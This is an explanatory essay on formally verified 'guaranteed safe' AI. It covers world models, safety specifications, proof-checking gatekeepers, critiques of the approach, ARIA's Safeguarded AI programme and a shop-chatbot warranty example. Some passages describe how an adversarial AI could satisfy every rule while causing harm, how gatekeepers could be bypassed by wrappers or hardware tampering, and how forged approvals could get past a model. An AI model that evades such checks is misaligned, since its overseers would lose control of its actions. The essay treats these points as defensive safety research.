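Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework, and Tegmark and Omohundro are among its authors. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components besides the AI itself:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
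- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation, that holds relative to the world model.

The refund rule needs little modelling because the payment records show whether the assistant broke it. A rule that no customer may lose money because of a wrong answer would need much more, since the loss happens after the conversation. If $S$ is the system, $\varphi$ the specification and $W$ the set of worlds that the designers consider possible, one form of the guarantee is

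$$\forall w \in W:\quad \Pr\nolimits_w[\,S \text{ violates } \varphi\,] \le \varepsilon$$

Each world in $W$ includes the probabilities of events whose odds are known, such as a parcel getting lost. If nobody knows the odds, as with which trick a fraudster will try, $W$ contains a separate world for each possibility.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. A rulebook in English that an AI interprets is at level 2 of 7 for specifications. For verifiers, ordinary testing is near the bottom, and a proven upper limit on the probability of failure is near the top. The highest level for world models uses no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The shop's proof about refunds comes close to this because it holds whatever the customer does, but it still assumes that the payment system and its records work.

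A proof relative to a world model applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\delta$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\delta)^n$. When $\delta$ is 0.1%, this bound is about 37% for 1,000 steps, so a guarantee over a long period needs an extremely accurate model.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

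Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. The argument has four premises:

1. A proof applies to symbols and rules. To prove something about the world, one first needs rules that describe the relevant part of it.
2. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules for the things that matter most, such as human bodies and minds. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
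3. Even with complete rules, a prediction needs accurate data about the starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
4. AI that merely matches human experts would not change this soon, because human experts have already worked on these problems for decades.

Dickson concludes that any guarantees will cover only rough approximations of the world over short periods. For example, engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. They proved that the software was free of certain faults, not that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

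Dickson also points out that a proof about a machine is useful only if the machine you are using is the one the proof describes. A customer who talks to a chatbot over the internet cannot check this.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of the third premise. They note that even with perfect physics, we cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and to allow cautiously for what remains unknown.

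The second premise is more open to challenge, because a world model can allow for more outcomes than ever happen, so it doesn't have to predict the exact one. Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers build bridges using tables of material strengths and design rules with known limits, without simulating every atom. Omohundro adds that designers can choose systems that are easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones.

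But the rules for bridges are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI could instead search for a design that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practices would not withstand powerful adversaries and argues that this makes proofs more necessary. The proofs would then have to cover everything such adversaries could do, which requires an even better model.

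### The case of the DNA machine

The disagreement is clearest over machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would make biological designs only if they were "provably safe for humans", and that DNA machines would operate only with a proof of safety. Dickson objects that such a proof would mean simulating a virus inside a human body for years. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

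Omohundro replies that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would make only the sequences on that list. He says they never meant a system that works out which sequences are safe.

This is much easier to prove, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. The machine can check each request in advance, as the shop's policy engine does. A proof would have to show that the software makes the comparison correctly and that nobody can bypass the check, including by tampering with the hardware.

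The narrower target is realistic but weaker than the 2023 wording. The proof would show that the machine makes only approved sequences. People would still have to rely on the board's judgement that those sequences are harmless, and a scientist who needed a new one would have to wait for approval.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers promise too much. Even a model with a few billion weights, Hatfield-Dodds notes, is far too large for current verifiers to handle usefully. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes proving safety relative to a world model and a specification. Someone must then show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds considers this the same problem again. On this view, researchers would do better to work out directly what could go wrong and why they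 think it would or wouldn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer a similar objection. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, where others can examine them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

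The second reply is weaker than the first. A proof has to cover every plan a dangerous AI might try, because the AI needs only one that works. The AI's predictions might also come from a network that nobody can check.

Moving the difficulty to a new assumption is worthwhile if that assumption is easier to check than the original claim. This is true for the refund rule, because a payment system and its records are easier to check than billions of weights. For the warranty rule, the difficulty moves from the network to the customer's mind, which may be no easier to model.

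Omohundro agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that verifying the weights of a large transformer is probably impractical. The model would instead have to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a "gatekeeper" would check the proof before the action took effect.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can replace capable AI. Ordinary code is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If developers release an AI that only answers questions, somebody can write a program that repeatedly prompts it for the best next action and carries out the answer. Gatekeepers would help only if every important action had to pass through one.

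### What became of the programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, nine teams began work on guarantees for practical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

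Later that year, ARIA cancelled its competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was improving faster than expected, and that general models seemed likely to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann has since become director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

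According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics. Still, the new focus avoids much of their objection, because software is already an exact description of what a computer should do. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel had already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

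Work on the broader idea continues. ARIA still funds theoretical work on proofs that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes safety by design among its research areas, but notes that verifiable world models are still hard to build. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, founded LawZero to develop an AI that monitors and restrains other AI systems. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments are funding it with 300 million Canadian dollars.

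### What cheap proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon write proofs much faster than people, and it now does. Fermat's Last Theorem states that for any whole number $n$ above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

Mathematicians have had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, but a proof assistant such as Lean needs every step, however trivial. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, people expected translating the proof into this form to take years. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote the complete computer-checked proof in 11 days.

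*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a larger project, in which the company's agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the roughly 15,000-page human proof of the classification of finite simple groups. They also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* (Mehta) reports that the company has since turned a 7,654-page reference work into about 16 million lines of checked code.

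Nobody needs to read such a proof to trust it. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the basic axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

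These projects make proofs about ordinary software much more practical. Verifying seL4 took people enormous effort, and the effort has usually grown steeply with the size of a system. If AI wrote the proofs, the company that supplies the shop's policy engine could verify the engine, the approval lookup and the queue that handles simultaneous refunds. AI could also repair the proofs after each update. The shop would then have far less reason to worry about bugs in the software between the formal rule and the payment.

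Even when AI can write proofs quickly, the shop still has to decide what to prove. Scientific American describes the classification of finite simple groups as a simple theorem with a gigantic proof. For the warranty rule, the hard part is writing the statement. AI could now produce a correct proof of the wrong statement in an afternoon, but that proof would be useless.

Even in mathematics, people have to check the statement being proved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem. They accepted the result, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. They could compare the Lean version with an official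 statement of the problem, but nobody has an official statement of what "misleading" means.

Ammann makes the same point about the programme's tools. As AI takes over the search for proofs, the specification and the assumptions around it are increasingly what people have to trust. AI can help with these too, by finding cases such as the two $300 refunds, but the shop still has to decide what should happen in them.

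A better prover also can't prove a claim that is false. Fermat's Last Theorem was true before anyone proved it, but the claim that the shop's assistant never accepts a forged approval may be false. If even one wording gets a forged approval past the network, no proof exists. The AI might find that wording instead, which would still be useful because the developer could retrain the model and attempt the proof again.

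The claim might also be true for no simple reason. A network might reject each kind of forgery through a different combination of weights, with nothing in its structure to explain why they all work. The shortest proof may then be almost as long as a check of every message. AI can find regularities that people have missed, but a shorter proof would need a regularity that this network doesn't have.

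### The warranty rule as a test

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, as an example of a rule that is hard to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. Whether a reply misleads depends mostly on the customer, so the shop's world model would need to describe:

- what the customer owns and how they use it, which determines the exclusions that matter to them;
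- what they believed about the warranty before the conversation;
- how each reply changes their beliefs, including what they infer from things the assistant leaves out;
- what they would have believed without the reply, since the assistant did not cause mistakes they already had.

Leaving the last point aside for simplicity, let $H$ be the set of ways in which customers might react. After a conversation $t$, the rule requires that

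$$\forall h \in H,\ \forall c:\quad \text{believes}_h(t,c) \Rightarrow \text{covers}(c)$$

In words, if a customer who reacts in way $h$ ends up believing that the warranty covers some kind of damage $c$, then the warranty does cover it. The shop can formalise the right-hand side from the terms of the warranty, but the left-hand side is about what the customer believes.

One option is to predict each customer's beliefs with a detailed model of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that such a model could be both highly accurate and understandable, and note that it would amount to an AGI. They suggest describing people by a set $H$ of possible behaviours and having the verifier check all of them. The result then depends on which reactions the shop includes in $H$.

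If $H$ includes every possible reaction, no reply passes. Some imaginable customer will read "accidental damage is not covered" and conclude the opposite.

If $H$ includes only customers who take each sentence literally and infer nothing more, the proof becomes manageable, because software only has to check each statement against the warranty's terms. But suppose a customer mentions that their toddler throws toys at the television, and the assistant replies, "This television comes with a two-year warranty." The sentence is true, so it passes the check, but the customer may well conclude that the warranty covers a screen broken by a toy.

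As a middle option, the shop could assume that once a reply mentions the warranty, customers believe it covers everything except the exclusions they have been shown. Any such reply would then have to list every exclusion. Software could add the list, and AI could prove that the software always does so. The replies would be long, and the proof would not cover customers who skip or misunderstand the list.

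Another specification would forbid replies that the model believes are misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this for harmful advice, but point out that it requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. The specification would also allow a misleading reply that the model believed was clear.

With the middle option, the shop can prove that no reply misleads a customer who reacts as assumed, but it has to ask customers to find out how many react that way. Suppose it surveys 3,000 randomly chosen customers after their conversations, and none has a false belief about what the warranty covers. The shop can then say with 95% confidence, as with clean tests, that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar customers come away with a false belief.
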